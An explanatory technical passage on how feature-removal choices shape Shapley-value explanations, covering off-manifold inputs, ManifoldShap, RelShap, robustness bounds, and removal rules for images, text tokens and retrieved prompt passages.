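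The two ideas can also be combined, as in the table's last row. Heskes and colleagues find some support in psychology for both ways of averaging. People seem to judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orders, but when events form a chain in time, they tend to blame the root cause.

The software package *shapr* (2025) implements both methods. The user supplies a partial causal ordering and, for causal Shapley values, states which groups of features share a hidden cause. These inputs are assumptions, so the quality of the scores depends on the user's knowledge of the subject.

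### Disagreements that survive a fixed question

Much of the dispute over symptom 2 ends once the analysts agree on which question to ask. If they ask whether editing its entry would change the model's output, the answer is no and the score is zero. If they ask whether learning whether a patient has it should change the prediction they expect, the answer is yes. Whether curing it would change the prediction depends on whether it causes symptom 1.

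People who agree on the question must still choose how to divide shared credit. Learning about symptom 2 raises the expected output by 0.3 if nothing else is known and by 0 if symptom 1 is known. The 0.15 is the average of these two values, but the question about information does not require averaging. The causal question also leaves the division open, since both 40 and 80 are defensible scores for the season.

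Two analysts who both ask the causal question can also disagree about which of the four causal stories in the table is true. All four produce exactly the same data, so collecting more records of the same kind will not settle the disagreement. The analysts would need an experiment or knowledge from outside the dataset.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the model. Janzing and colleagues treat it as a program that has an output for every possible record, so x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ are different models and should get different explanations. Frye and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because they agree on every patient who could exist. Two people who ask what the model relies on can therefore get different answers if they disagree about whether its output on an impossible record counts as evidence.

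## What unrealistic rebuilt inputs do to an explanation

Suppose no man is recorded as pregnant in a hospital's data. Of every 100 patients, 50 are men, 40 are women who are not pregnant and 10 are pregnant women. An analyst uses marginal removal to explain a prediction for one of the pregnant women. When the software keeps her pregnancy and draws a replacement sex from all patients, half of the rebuilt records describe a pregnant man.

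Such a record is an off-manifold input, meaning a rebuilt input that falls outside the manifold, the region of possible inputs that real data occupy. Each value is ordinary, but the combination is impossible, so checking one column at a time will not reveal the problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

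These records can be common. Lee and colleagues counted how often standard Shapley software breaks known rules that link columns, such as a rule that age determines life stage. On average, between 64% and 74% of the masks led to at least one violation, depending on the dataset and how the software sampled masks. All of their datasets had such rules, so the share may be lower for other tables.

### Two models that agree on every patient

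Model A returns 1 if the patient is pregnant and 0 otherwise. Model B returns 1 only if the patient is pregnant and female. The two models give the same output for all 100 patients, so no test on the hospital's data can distinguish them. The table gives v(S) under marginal removal for a pregnant woman.

| Kept features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sex | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| pregnancy | 1 | 0.5 |
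| both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of sex | 0 | 0.25 |
| Attribution of pregnancy | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The two explanations differ only because the models give different outputs for pregnant men. If a model returns c for a pregnant man and agrees with A and B on everyone else, the attribution of sex is (1 − c)/4. If c were 5, the attribution would be −1. The hospital's data provides no evidence about the value of c.

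### The extrapolation objection

The objection to such scores has three premises. First, training reduces a model's errors on the training records, and none of those records shows a pregnant man, so training does not favour any particular output for that combination. Second, the model's output for a pregnant man is therefore arbitrary, because it depends on how the learning method extrapolates. Third, marginal removal averages these outputs in with the others. In the example, they come from half of the rebuilt records used to compute v({pregnancy}). If all three premises hold, part of the score is an accident of model fitting, and a reader will mistake it for something the model learned from patients.

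Accuracy checks do not detect when unrealistic inputs distort an explanation. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the true function on all realistic data, with zero test error, and still have very different Shapley values from that function.

The first premise is hard to dispute for impossible records but weaker for rare ones. The third follows from the definition of marginal removal. The second depends on the type of model, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) provides the main evidence for it.

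They studied permutation importance, a global measure that shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much the model's error rises. This produces the same kind of rebuilt record as marginal removal of that feature alone. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent, except that the first two had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 records, they fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

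With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the order of their true coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the two correlated features above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regression's ranking did not change.

In a second experiment, the two correlated features had coefficients of 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting up from the least important. Larger samples removed the error in this rank when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the error shrank as the sample grew to 5,000 records, but the average rank never fell below 5.

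A simpler simulation shows what goes wrong in a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with it, so the 200 training records left the corner with high x₁ and low x₂ almost empty. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same leaf. The records in a leaf that covers this corner come mostly from outside it. In some trees they have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. The forest averages these trees, and its output in the corner varies with x₂ even though the true outcome does not. Neural networks fail differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data differed much more from each other away from the data than close to it.

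"Arbitrary" therefore describes the neural networks better than the forests, whose errors follow a pattern. It does not describe the linear regression, although that model also processed records from the empty corners. Hooker and colleagues conclude that permutation misleads only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. They also accept that extrapolation explains only part of the effect in forests, because two correlated features carry a strong joint signal and trees split on them more often.

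An earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), gives a real example in which a random forest predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when the researchers permuted it and reused the forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the permuted data. The gap may reflect more than extrapolation, because a new forest can also learn to use other columns in place of temperature.

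All of this concerns average importance, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of single predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues list SHAP among the methods with the same weakness, but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically measured how strong the effect is for SHAP.

Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate attributions built on unrealistic inputs.

### Unusual inputs as part of the model

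A defender of marginal removal can accept all three premises and deny that the result is a flaw, because Model B's output of 0 for a pregnant man is as much a part of its behaviour as any other output. Hooker and colleagues allow for this reply. They want to learn about the process that generated the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which summarises the behaviour of a fixed, trained model. For a fixed model, they say, the right measure of importance depends on the application.

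The reply is most convincing when unusual records can reach the model. A clerk may enter the wrong sex for a pregnant patient. The hospital may also treat a transgender man who is pregnant, so a combination missing from the training data can still describe a real patient. Model A would return 1 for both patients and model B would return 0. An engineer needs to know about that difference, but conditional attributions would hide it.

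Attributions are still a clumsy way to find such a fault. The engineer cannot tell from a score of 0.25 for sex which rebuilt records produced it. If she suspects a problem, she can run both models on a record of a pregnant man and compare the outputs, which takes one prediction from each. The reply also doesn't justify including those outputs in the pregnant woman's own explanation, unless she or her doctor can use a comparison with a pregnant man.

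### Discarding inputs outside the manifold

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

Z is the region of realistic inputs. If the intervention only overwrites entries in the record, as Janzing and colleagues assume, the method is the same as marginal removal, except that the software discards every rebuilt input outside Z before averaging the model's output. The analyst can define Z as all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold ε, or as the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data. In practice, a second model has to estimate which inputs lie in Z.

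The next table extends the hospital example to a man who is not pregnant. Each cell gives the attributions of sex and pregnancy, in that order.

| Removal rule | Pregnant woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model A | 0, 0.9 | 0, −0.1 |
| Marginal, model B | 0.25, 0.65 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.05, 0.85 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| ManifoldShap, either model | 0, 0.9 | −0.05, −0.05 |

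ManifoldShap gives models A and B the same explanation because it never uses their outputs for pregnant men. More generally, if two models' outputs differ by at most δ inside Z, their values v(S) differ by at most δ for every set S.

The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can now get a nonzero score. Model A does not use sex, yet sex scores −0.05 for the man. When the software keeps "male" and removes pregnancy, 10% of the rebuilt records describe pregnant men. Discarding them lowers the average output from 0.1 to 0, and the method attributes part of that drop to sex. Lowering ε enlarges Z and brings the scores closer to those without the restriction, but it also allows more inputs far from the data.

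Taufiq and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on two features with a correlation of 0.85, where the true output was equal to the first feature. They explained 500 points, changed the function only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data, and explained the points again. Without ManifoldShap's restriction, the irrelevant second feature never had the larger score before the change, but it did for more than half of the points afterwards. With ManifoldShap, the share of such points rose from 4% to about 10%. Conditional removal gave the irrelevant feature the larger score for more than 30% of the points even before the change.

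Another test of ManifoldShap used classifiers that relied only on race for realistic records, with data on 6,172 criminal defendants and a second dataset on crime in American communities. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The other methods tested ranked irrelevant columns first more often than race. However, ManifoldShap used the exact region in which the classifiers relied on race, so the test does not show how well it works when its estimate of that region is poor.

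### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh and colleagues (2022) avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying each output by the density p of the rebuilt input. Taufiq and colleagues give their formula for a baseline b as:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

A second version averages this product over many baselines. An impossible record has a density of zero, so it adds nothing to v(S), and a rare record adds little. Weighting by density also limits how much v(S) can differ between two models. Suppose the models may differ widely where data are scarce but only slightly where data are plentiful, so that |f₁ − f₂| × p never exceeds δ. With a single baseline, their values of v(S) then differ by at most δ, because the difference is that product for one rebuilt input. ManifoldShap with a density threshold ε has a looser limit of δ/ε.

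The drawback is that the scores explain f × p instead of f. In the example of the pregnant woman, with a man who is not pregnant as the baseline and the shares of patients as densities, v is non-zero only when both features are kept, where it equals 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Each feature gets 0.05 under either model. Sex receives half the credit even in model A, which does not use it, and the scores add up to 0.1 instead of 1 because only a tenth of patients are pregnant women.

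Taufiq and colleagues construct a worse case, in which two features are independent and standard normal and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so multiplying the model by the density cancels x₁, and the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero for every input. In their two-feature experiment, the version that averages over baselines gave the irrelevant feature the larger score for about 20% of the points before any change to the function. They are promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the cancellation by hand.

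### Completing records by known rules

RelShap, the method of Lee and colleagues, replaces an estimated region with explicit rules. It draws the removed features from:

P(X_rest | the record (x_S, X_rest) satisfies Σ)

Here Σ is a set of rules that the software collects from the database design, the query that produced the table and patterns in the data. The user then reviews the rules. If Σ contains only the rule that men are not pregnant, RelShap gives the same scores as ManifoldShap in the hospital example, because the rule and the region exclude the same records.

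RelShap guarantees that no completed record breaks a rule in Σ. However, as with ManifoldShap, a feature the model does not use can gain credit through its link to one it does use. The rules also allow many unlikely records. For example, no rule forbids a very low income with a very large mortgage, so RelShap can still create that combination when it uses a marginal background.

Lee and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP and RelShap on a function that returned 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an extra term that applied only when age and life stage contradicted each other. As they increased this term, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age more often, while RelShap always ranked age first.

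| Method | Masks that led to a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap's result was almost guaranteed because the rule it enforced also defined the correct answer. The two middle rows are more informative because they show that an estimated manifold and an estimated conditional distribution can both allow impossible records, even with only two features.

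In most configurations on nine other datasets, RelShap's rules changed feature rankings by more than random variation would. These datasets had no known correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the rankings improved. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people, and they warn that small datasets can suggest false rules. For example, the software could infer from the hospital's table that men are never pregnant and exclude a combination that describes the transgender patient.

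### Limits on how far scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove upper bounds on how much attributions change when the model or the input changes. For Shapley values with d features, the bound for a change of model from f to f′ is:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × (largest difference between f and f′)

The removal rule determines which inputs to search for the largest difference between two models. Under conditional removal, the search covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce. Models A and B never differ on those inputs, so the bound on the distance between their attributions is zero. Under a fixed baseline or marginal removal, the search covers every conceivable input. A and B differ by up to 1 across these inputs, so their marginal attributions could be as much as 2.83 apart. The actual distance for the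 pregnant woman is 0.35.

A finer bound applies to each set of kept features. Let Q be the probability that a rebuilt input lands in a region where the two models differ by at most D, and let B be the largest absolute output of either model. Then:

|v_f(S) − v_f′(S)| ≤ D × Q + 2B × (1 − Q)

When the software keeps only the woman's pregnancy, Q is 0.5 and D is 0, so the bound is 1, while the actual difference is 0.5. ManifoldShap makes Q equal to 1 for its chosen region, so only D remains in the bound. Conditional removal also makes Q equal to 1 if the region includes all possible inputs, but not if it leaves out rare ones. Taufiq and colleagues prove that conditional removal lacks their guarantee because changing a model only on very rare records can still greatly change its conditional scores.

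For a small change in the input, the comparison between the rules is reversed. The bound here is 2√d times the distance between the two inputs, times a factor that depends on the removal rule. Under a baseline or marginal removal, that factor is L, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. Under conditional removal it is L + 2BM, where M limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes as the kept values change. M is zero for independent features and grows with dependence. For two normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and with L and B both equal to 1, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives these factors:

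| Correlation | Baseline or marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11.0 |

Strong correlation between features makes marginal removal produce unrealistic inputs. An analyst can switch to conditional removal to avoid these inputs, but the correlation then weakens the guarantee that similar patients will receive similar explanations.

These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often far too cautious. The main results also assume exact values of v(S), so they leave out the estimation error that conditional removal adds in practice. Still, the factor L appears under every removal rule, so making the model smoother may help with all of them. When Lin and colleagues penalised large weights while training networks on wine data, the Shapley values became more stable under small input changes with baseline,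 marginal and conditional removal.

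## Removing image regions, words and tokens

To remove a feature from a record in a table, an analyst can replace its value with one from the same column in another record. Photographs have no equivalent of columns, because the same pixel can show sky in one picture and a wall in the next. If the classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel, the analyst can't leave the removed region empty. She can cover it with grey, but a grey patch has a colour and edges, and a classifier can respond to it as it would to any other object.

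A word is easier to leave out than an image region, but deleting it can change the meaning of the sentence. Deleting "only" from "The film is not only good" turns praise into criticism. It also moves "good" next to "not", which matters to a model that uses word order. A removal rule for images or text can therefore fail by leaving some of the removed content behind or by adding something that was never there.

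### What each fill leaves and adds

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs along their exact outlines. They filled the gaps in four ways, including generative inpainting, where a neural network fills in plausible background. A classifier that recognised 92.3% of the original birds still classified some of the filled pictures correctly.

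| Fill inside the bird's outline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

When a bird is replaced with grey, its outline can still help the classifier identify it. This leak is worst when the removed region follows an object's edge, as LIME's superpixels often do, and smaller when the software removes square patches. Some of the correct answers may instead come from the background, since the inpainted pictures still show water or branches that suggest one species over another. This makes the low figure for noise hard to interpret. The bird's outline stays visible under noise, so the noise may have kept the classifier from using the background as well.

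Pixels set to zero are grey here because Agarwal and Nguyen had already subtracted the average colour during preprocessing. In raw pixel values, zero would be black.

Blurring keeps the most information about the original region because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixels around it. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every λ pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With σ = 10, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast, while those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this blur removes the detail of a bird's feathers but leaves its body as a soft patch of the right colour.

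Agarwal and Nguyen also completely blurred 2,000 images. The average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If an image has an output of 0.90 before blurring and 0.32 after, only 0.58 is left to divide among its regions. The evidence from broad shapes and colours that remain after blurring is included in φ₀, so no region gets credit for it.

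| Fill | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | the outline of the gap | a flat shape with sharp edges |
| The region's own mean colour | the outline and the average colour | a flat shape, often with softer edges |
| Blur | broad shapes and colours | an out-of-focus patch |
| Noise | the outline of the gap | a texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Inpainting | whatever the surroundings imply | invented content, sometimes with visible errors |

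### Inpainting and what it assumes

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies conditional removal to images, using a generative model to fill the removed region with likely content. Chang and colleagues accept that this model limits how good their explanations can be.

One study compared ways of filling in removed pixels. It removed random pixels from 1,000 images, filled the gaps and recorded a classifier's probability for the correct class. Randomly scattered gaps should rarely hide the whole object, so a large drop in probability suggests that the fill disturbed the classifier. Filling with the mean colour, blur or noise led to much lower probabilities than filling with either of two generative models.

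The disturbance can be large. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the car with a grey patch, the probability fell to 0.391. When they instead greyed out superpixels in the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the background matters more than the car. When the inpainter filled the same background regions, the probability fell less, and it dropped substantially only when the whole car was removed.

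The same problem affects LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it on 200 images with 500 masks each, and the classifier assigned about 20.5% of the greyed images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). For many greyed images, it gave the correct class a probability near zero whichever superpixels were missing. LIME's regression then has little variation to fit, so its scores can change with the random seed. LIME-G, which inpaints the removed regions, gave more consistent scores across seeds on average, although ordinary LIME was more consistent on most images of birds and medium-sized objects.

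Consistent scores can still be wrong, and the evidence on accuracy is weaker. One common test compares a box around the high-scoring pixels with a box that people drew around the object, and counts an error if the two overlap too little. LIME's error rate was 28.05% with grey and 26.55% with inpainting. Chang and colleagues used their own method to compare six fills, and their strongest inpainter had the highest error rate, 57.0%, against 46.7% for a simple average of nearby pixels. The same inpainter did best on another test, which crops the picture to the highlighted region and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object. The two tests can rank fills differently because a classifier may recognise a bird from its head alone, while the box people drew surrounds the whole bird.

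Researchers also disagree about which part of the picture to inpaint. A method can search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, or for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is inpainted. Chang and colleagues prefer to preserve the prediction, because a search for a destructive region can exploit any artefact that pushes the classifier towards one of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer removal, because their inpainter had learned to fill gaps in a scene and failed when it had to generate a whole scene around an object, pasting feathers and beaks into the background. Analysts who use Shapley values can't choose between the two, because the calculation requires both masks that keep almost everything and masks that keep almost nothing, and the inpainter will be unreliable for some of them.

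Even a perfect inpainter changes what the scores mean. When part of the freight car was missing, the inpainter completed the car, so the prediction changed less. That part then gets a low score, even if the classifier relies on it, because the inpainter can infer it from the rest of the car. Correlated columns in a table raise the same choice between scoring a feature by how much the model relies on it and scoring it by what it adds to the other features.

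### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use "missingness bias" for errors caused by how an analyst blanks out a region rather than by the loss of its content. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here in a 14 × 14 grid, and turns each patch into a token, a vector that encodes the patch's content and position. Its attention layers can combine information across any number of tokens, so an analyst can drop the tokens for the removed patches and run the model on the rest.

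In one experiment, patches were removed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. With half of each picture removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class, and its predictions stayed spread across the classes.

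This comparison changes both the model and the removal rule. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. Most of the improvement remained, so much of it comes from the transformer itself. Dropping the tokens instead improved results further. For the ResNet, using other fill colours, or superpixels instead of square patches, gave results similar to black squares. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise fully blurred pictures, so the ResNet may have done better only because the blur had not removed the content.

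The bias also depends on training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on pictures with half the patches blacked out, most of the bias disappeared. Their figures for networks trained on complete photographs, with only random crops and flips, may therefore not apply to a newer model trained differently. An analyst can check her own model by blanking a random quarter of the patches in each of a few thousand pictures. If the predictions concentrate in a few unrelated classes, the fill is probably responsible.

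To measure the effect on LIME, Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight fill colours and compared the sets of highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the sets agreed almost as poorly as random ones. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because a dropped token has no colour to vary. This agreement shows that dropping tokens removes the arbitrary choice of colour, but not that the explanations are correct.

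A second experiment gives some evidence about whether the explanations were correct. The researchers removed the highest-scoring patches according to each of four explanations: the model's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other type of network, and a random one. For the ResNet, the prediction changed about equally fast with all four. For the transformer, it changed fastest with the model's own explanation and changed little with the random one. It is still unclear whether the ResNet's explanations were bad, because the test also blacks out patches, which introduces the same bias.

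### Preparing a vision transformer for gaps

Dropping tokens lets a transformer run on part of a picture, but a model that has only processed complete pictures may still respond oddly. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) tested this in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* using attention masking, which removes a token's influence without shortening the input. In each layer, a token takes a weighted average of information from all tokens. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst wants to remove the first. Setting its score to a large negative number before the model converts scores into weights gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Setting its weight to zero after the conversion gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only half the original total. The mask has to apply in every layer, because any unmasked layer would let the other tokens take in information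 from the removed one.

They compared attention masking with four other removal methods that need no extra training: setting the attention weights to zero after computing them, zeroing the patches, zeroing the token vectors, and pasting in random patches from other images. Most of the methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the output probabilities moved increasingly far from those for the full image. Fine-tuning the model on randomly masked images greatly reduced this drift. Attention masking and zeroing the patches then did about equally well, so training the model on masked images mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

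Jain and colleagues had concluded that retraining was unnecessary for vision transformers. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues mostly counted how often the predicted class changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee compared the full set of probabilities. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted class stays the same but v(S) falls by 0.4. The stricter measure is the relevant one for attributions because they depend on v(S).

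The method that Covert, Kim and Lee built on this, ViT Shapley, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's full-picture output from randomly masked pictures. This copy is a surrogate model of the kind described earlier for tables.
2. Train a second transformer, the explainer, to output a score for every patch. Its training loss is the average of (v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ)², where the sum covers the patches in S, v comes from the surrogate, and the Shapley formula determines how often each mask occurs.
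3. Run the explainer once on each new picture. A correction to its output makes the scores add up to v(full) − v(∅).

The explainer can be trained without exact Shapley values as targets, because those values minimise the second-stage loss. Its scores were about as accurate as those from Kernel SHAP with 120,000 model runs per picture.

Covert, Kim and Lee also proved a limit on the explainer's error. The average distance between its scores and the exact ones is at most √(2H × gap), where gap is how far the loss is above its minimum and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85, for 196 patches. A gap of 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.034 for the whole set of scores. The minimum is unknown in practice, so users cannot calculate the limit for their own explainers. The limit also covers only the distance from the surrogate's Shapley values. If the surrogate differs from the original classifier, even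 a perfect explainer will reproduce that difference.

### Ways to remove a word

Text models also process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so several of the same rules apply.

| Rule | What replaces the word | Positions of later words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | shift by one |
| Padding token | a symbol that normally fills out short texts | unchanged |
| Mask token | a symbol that stands for a hidden word | unchanged |
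| Zeroed vector | a token vector of zeros | unchanged |
| Attention masking | nothing | unchanged |
| Sampled words | likely words, with the outputs averaged | unchanged |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that attention masking differs from deletion because it leaves token positions unchanged. It also reports that sampling replacement words takes over ten times as long as the other rules it uses.

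Replacing a word with a special token can mislead a model that has not learned what the token means. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns to use its mask token during initial training by predicting hidden words. But fine-tuning BERT to classify reviews usually involves only complete reviews, so the resulting classifier has not been trained to classify reviews with masked words. A padding token in the middle of a sentence is also unfamiliar to the model because padding normally comes at the end.

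Zeroing a word's vector is more flexible than removing the word, because the vector can also be scaled down partway, for example by multiplying it by 0.25. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses this partial masking to train a network that learns which words to mask. Such training requires small changes in the mask to produce small changes in the output. A zeroed position still produces an output, so if the classifier combines the outputs from all positions, the mask has to be applied to those outputs too.

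### One negation under three rules

An invented classifier of film reviews shows how the rules differ. It returns the probability that a review is positive: 0.1 if "not" comes directly before "good", 0.9 if "good" appears without "not" directly before it, and 0.5 if "good" is absent. The review is "The film is not good", and the software keeps or removes only "not" and "good".

Suppose the classifier was not trained on the mask token, and each mask token in the input moves its output a quarter of the way towards 0.5. For sampled words, suppose a language model completes "The film is" with "not good" 10% of the time, "not" followed by another word 10%, another word followed by "good" 40%, and two other words 40%.

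| Words kept | Deletion | Mask token | Sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Under all three rules, "not" lowers the output, but by different amounts. With the mask token, part of the difference comes from the unfamiliar symbol. With sampled words, the language model sometimes samples "not" again, so removing it raises the output only to 0.74. But φ₀ is higher because the language model gives favourable reviews a higher probability, which makes the final score for "not" the most negative of the three.

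The score of 0 for "good" under deletion is an average of two opposite effects. Adding "good" to "The film is" raises the output by 0.4, and adding it after "not" lowers the output by 0.4. A method that removes one word at a time would measure only the second effect and give "good" a score of −0.4.

Attention masking gives the same scores as deletion for this sentence, but the two methods differ on "The film is not only good", for which the classifier outputs 0.9. Deleting "only" puts "not" next to "good", and the output falls to 0.1. Attention masking leaves a gap of one position between them, so the output stays at 0.9. The score of "only" is therefore 0.8 under deletion and 0 under attention masking. Both scores describe the classifier correctly, because "only" affects the output just by separating "not" from "good".

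Hiding a negation can also mislead the person who reads the explanation. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital note recording that a patient denies chest pain. The full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation that highlights only the words in favour of readmission may omit "denies", and the highlighted words could then suggest an 80% chance.

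### Averaging over replacement words

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rule in the last column of the table, a form of conditional removal that takes its distribution from BERT. To remove a word, the method masks it and uses BERT to compute the probability of every word that could replace it. It then runs the classifier with each likely replacement and averages the outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

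The word's score is the base-2 log-odds for the original sentence minus the base-2 log-odds of this average. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, but skipping those with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 on average and barely changed the scores.

One of their examples is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 in log-odds. Replacing it with "not" lowered the output to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position. BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009, and that replacement hardly changed the output. If all other candidates left the output at 0.979, the average weighted by BERT's probabilities would be 0.978, and the comma's score would be about 0.07.

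In a larger comparison on film reviews, Kim and colleagues used people's labels of individual words as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with sampled replacements and 0.175 with padding. This supports their claim that padding inflates the scores of unimportant words, but the labels only show which words express sentiment, and the classifiers may use other words. Two of the three review classifiers were right less than 80% of the time, so they may have relied on some neutral words.

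Scores also depend on the language model that proposes the replacements. With the standard version of BERT, the words "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631. After the researchers trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. Reviews are likely to mention a film, so the further-trained BERT usually filled the gap with a word for a film.

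Replacing a word with a language model's suggestions can hide the classifier's dependence on that word. Suppose a classifier detects texts about New York by looking for "York". After "New", a language model might propose "York" 95% of the time, so the average output hardly changes and "York" scores close to zero. Deleting the word would show that the classifier depends on it. An engineer testing how the classifier handles typing errors needs the deletion result.

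Removing many words at once is harder because BERT is trained with only a small share of the words hidden, and its guesses get worse when more are hidden. For this reason, Kim and colleagues stopped replacing words at 20% of a sentence in one of their tests. Computing Shapley values requires masks that hide far more of the sentence.

### Prompts and retrieved passages

A prompt to a large language model may contain instructions, a question and passages that a search system has retrieved. An analyst can treat each passage as a feature and ask which ones the answer depended on. Because the output is text, she first needs a number to explain. One option is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate the probability the model assigns to it when some passages are missing. She could instead generate a new answer for each set of removed passages, but she would then also need a way to measure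 how similar two answers are.

Deleting a passage from a prompt is less disruptive than deleting a word from a sentence, because a prompt with two passages instead of three is still ordinary, unlike a sentence without its verb. But deleting a passage creates a contradiction if the instructions mention three passages or the answer refers to "the second document". And if the instructions tell the model to answer only from the passages, it may refuse to answer when all of them are removed. The original answer then becomes very improbable because of the instruction, but the explanation attributes the whole drop in probability to the passages.

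Retrieved text often contains duplicates, so the choice of summary method also affects the scores. Suppose two passages both give a museum's opening hours, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with either passage or both, and 0.1 with neither. Removing one passage at a time gives each a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.4. If the model had already learned the opening hours in training, the probability with neither passage might be 0.85, and each Shapley value would fall to 0.025. A low score means that the model didn't need the passage. It doesn't show whether the passage supports the answer, which is what a reader checking citations wants to know.

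Attention masking keeps the remaining passages in their original positions, but it requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send text to a company's model has to delete or replace words instead.

*SyntaxShap* (2024), which proposes a method for explaining generated text, tested whether the removal rule affects comparisons between explanation methods. It kept the tokens that each method marked as important and removed the rest, either by masking attention or by substituting random tokens. The two rules gave similar results for Mistral 7B (2023). For GPT-2 (2019), substituting random tokens made the explanations look slightly less faithful, perhaps because it changed the context of the remaining words. The methods ranked in the same order under both rules.

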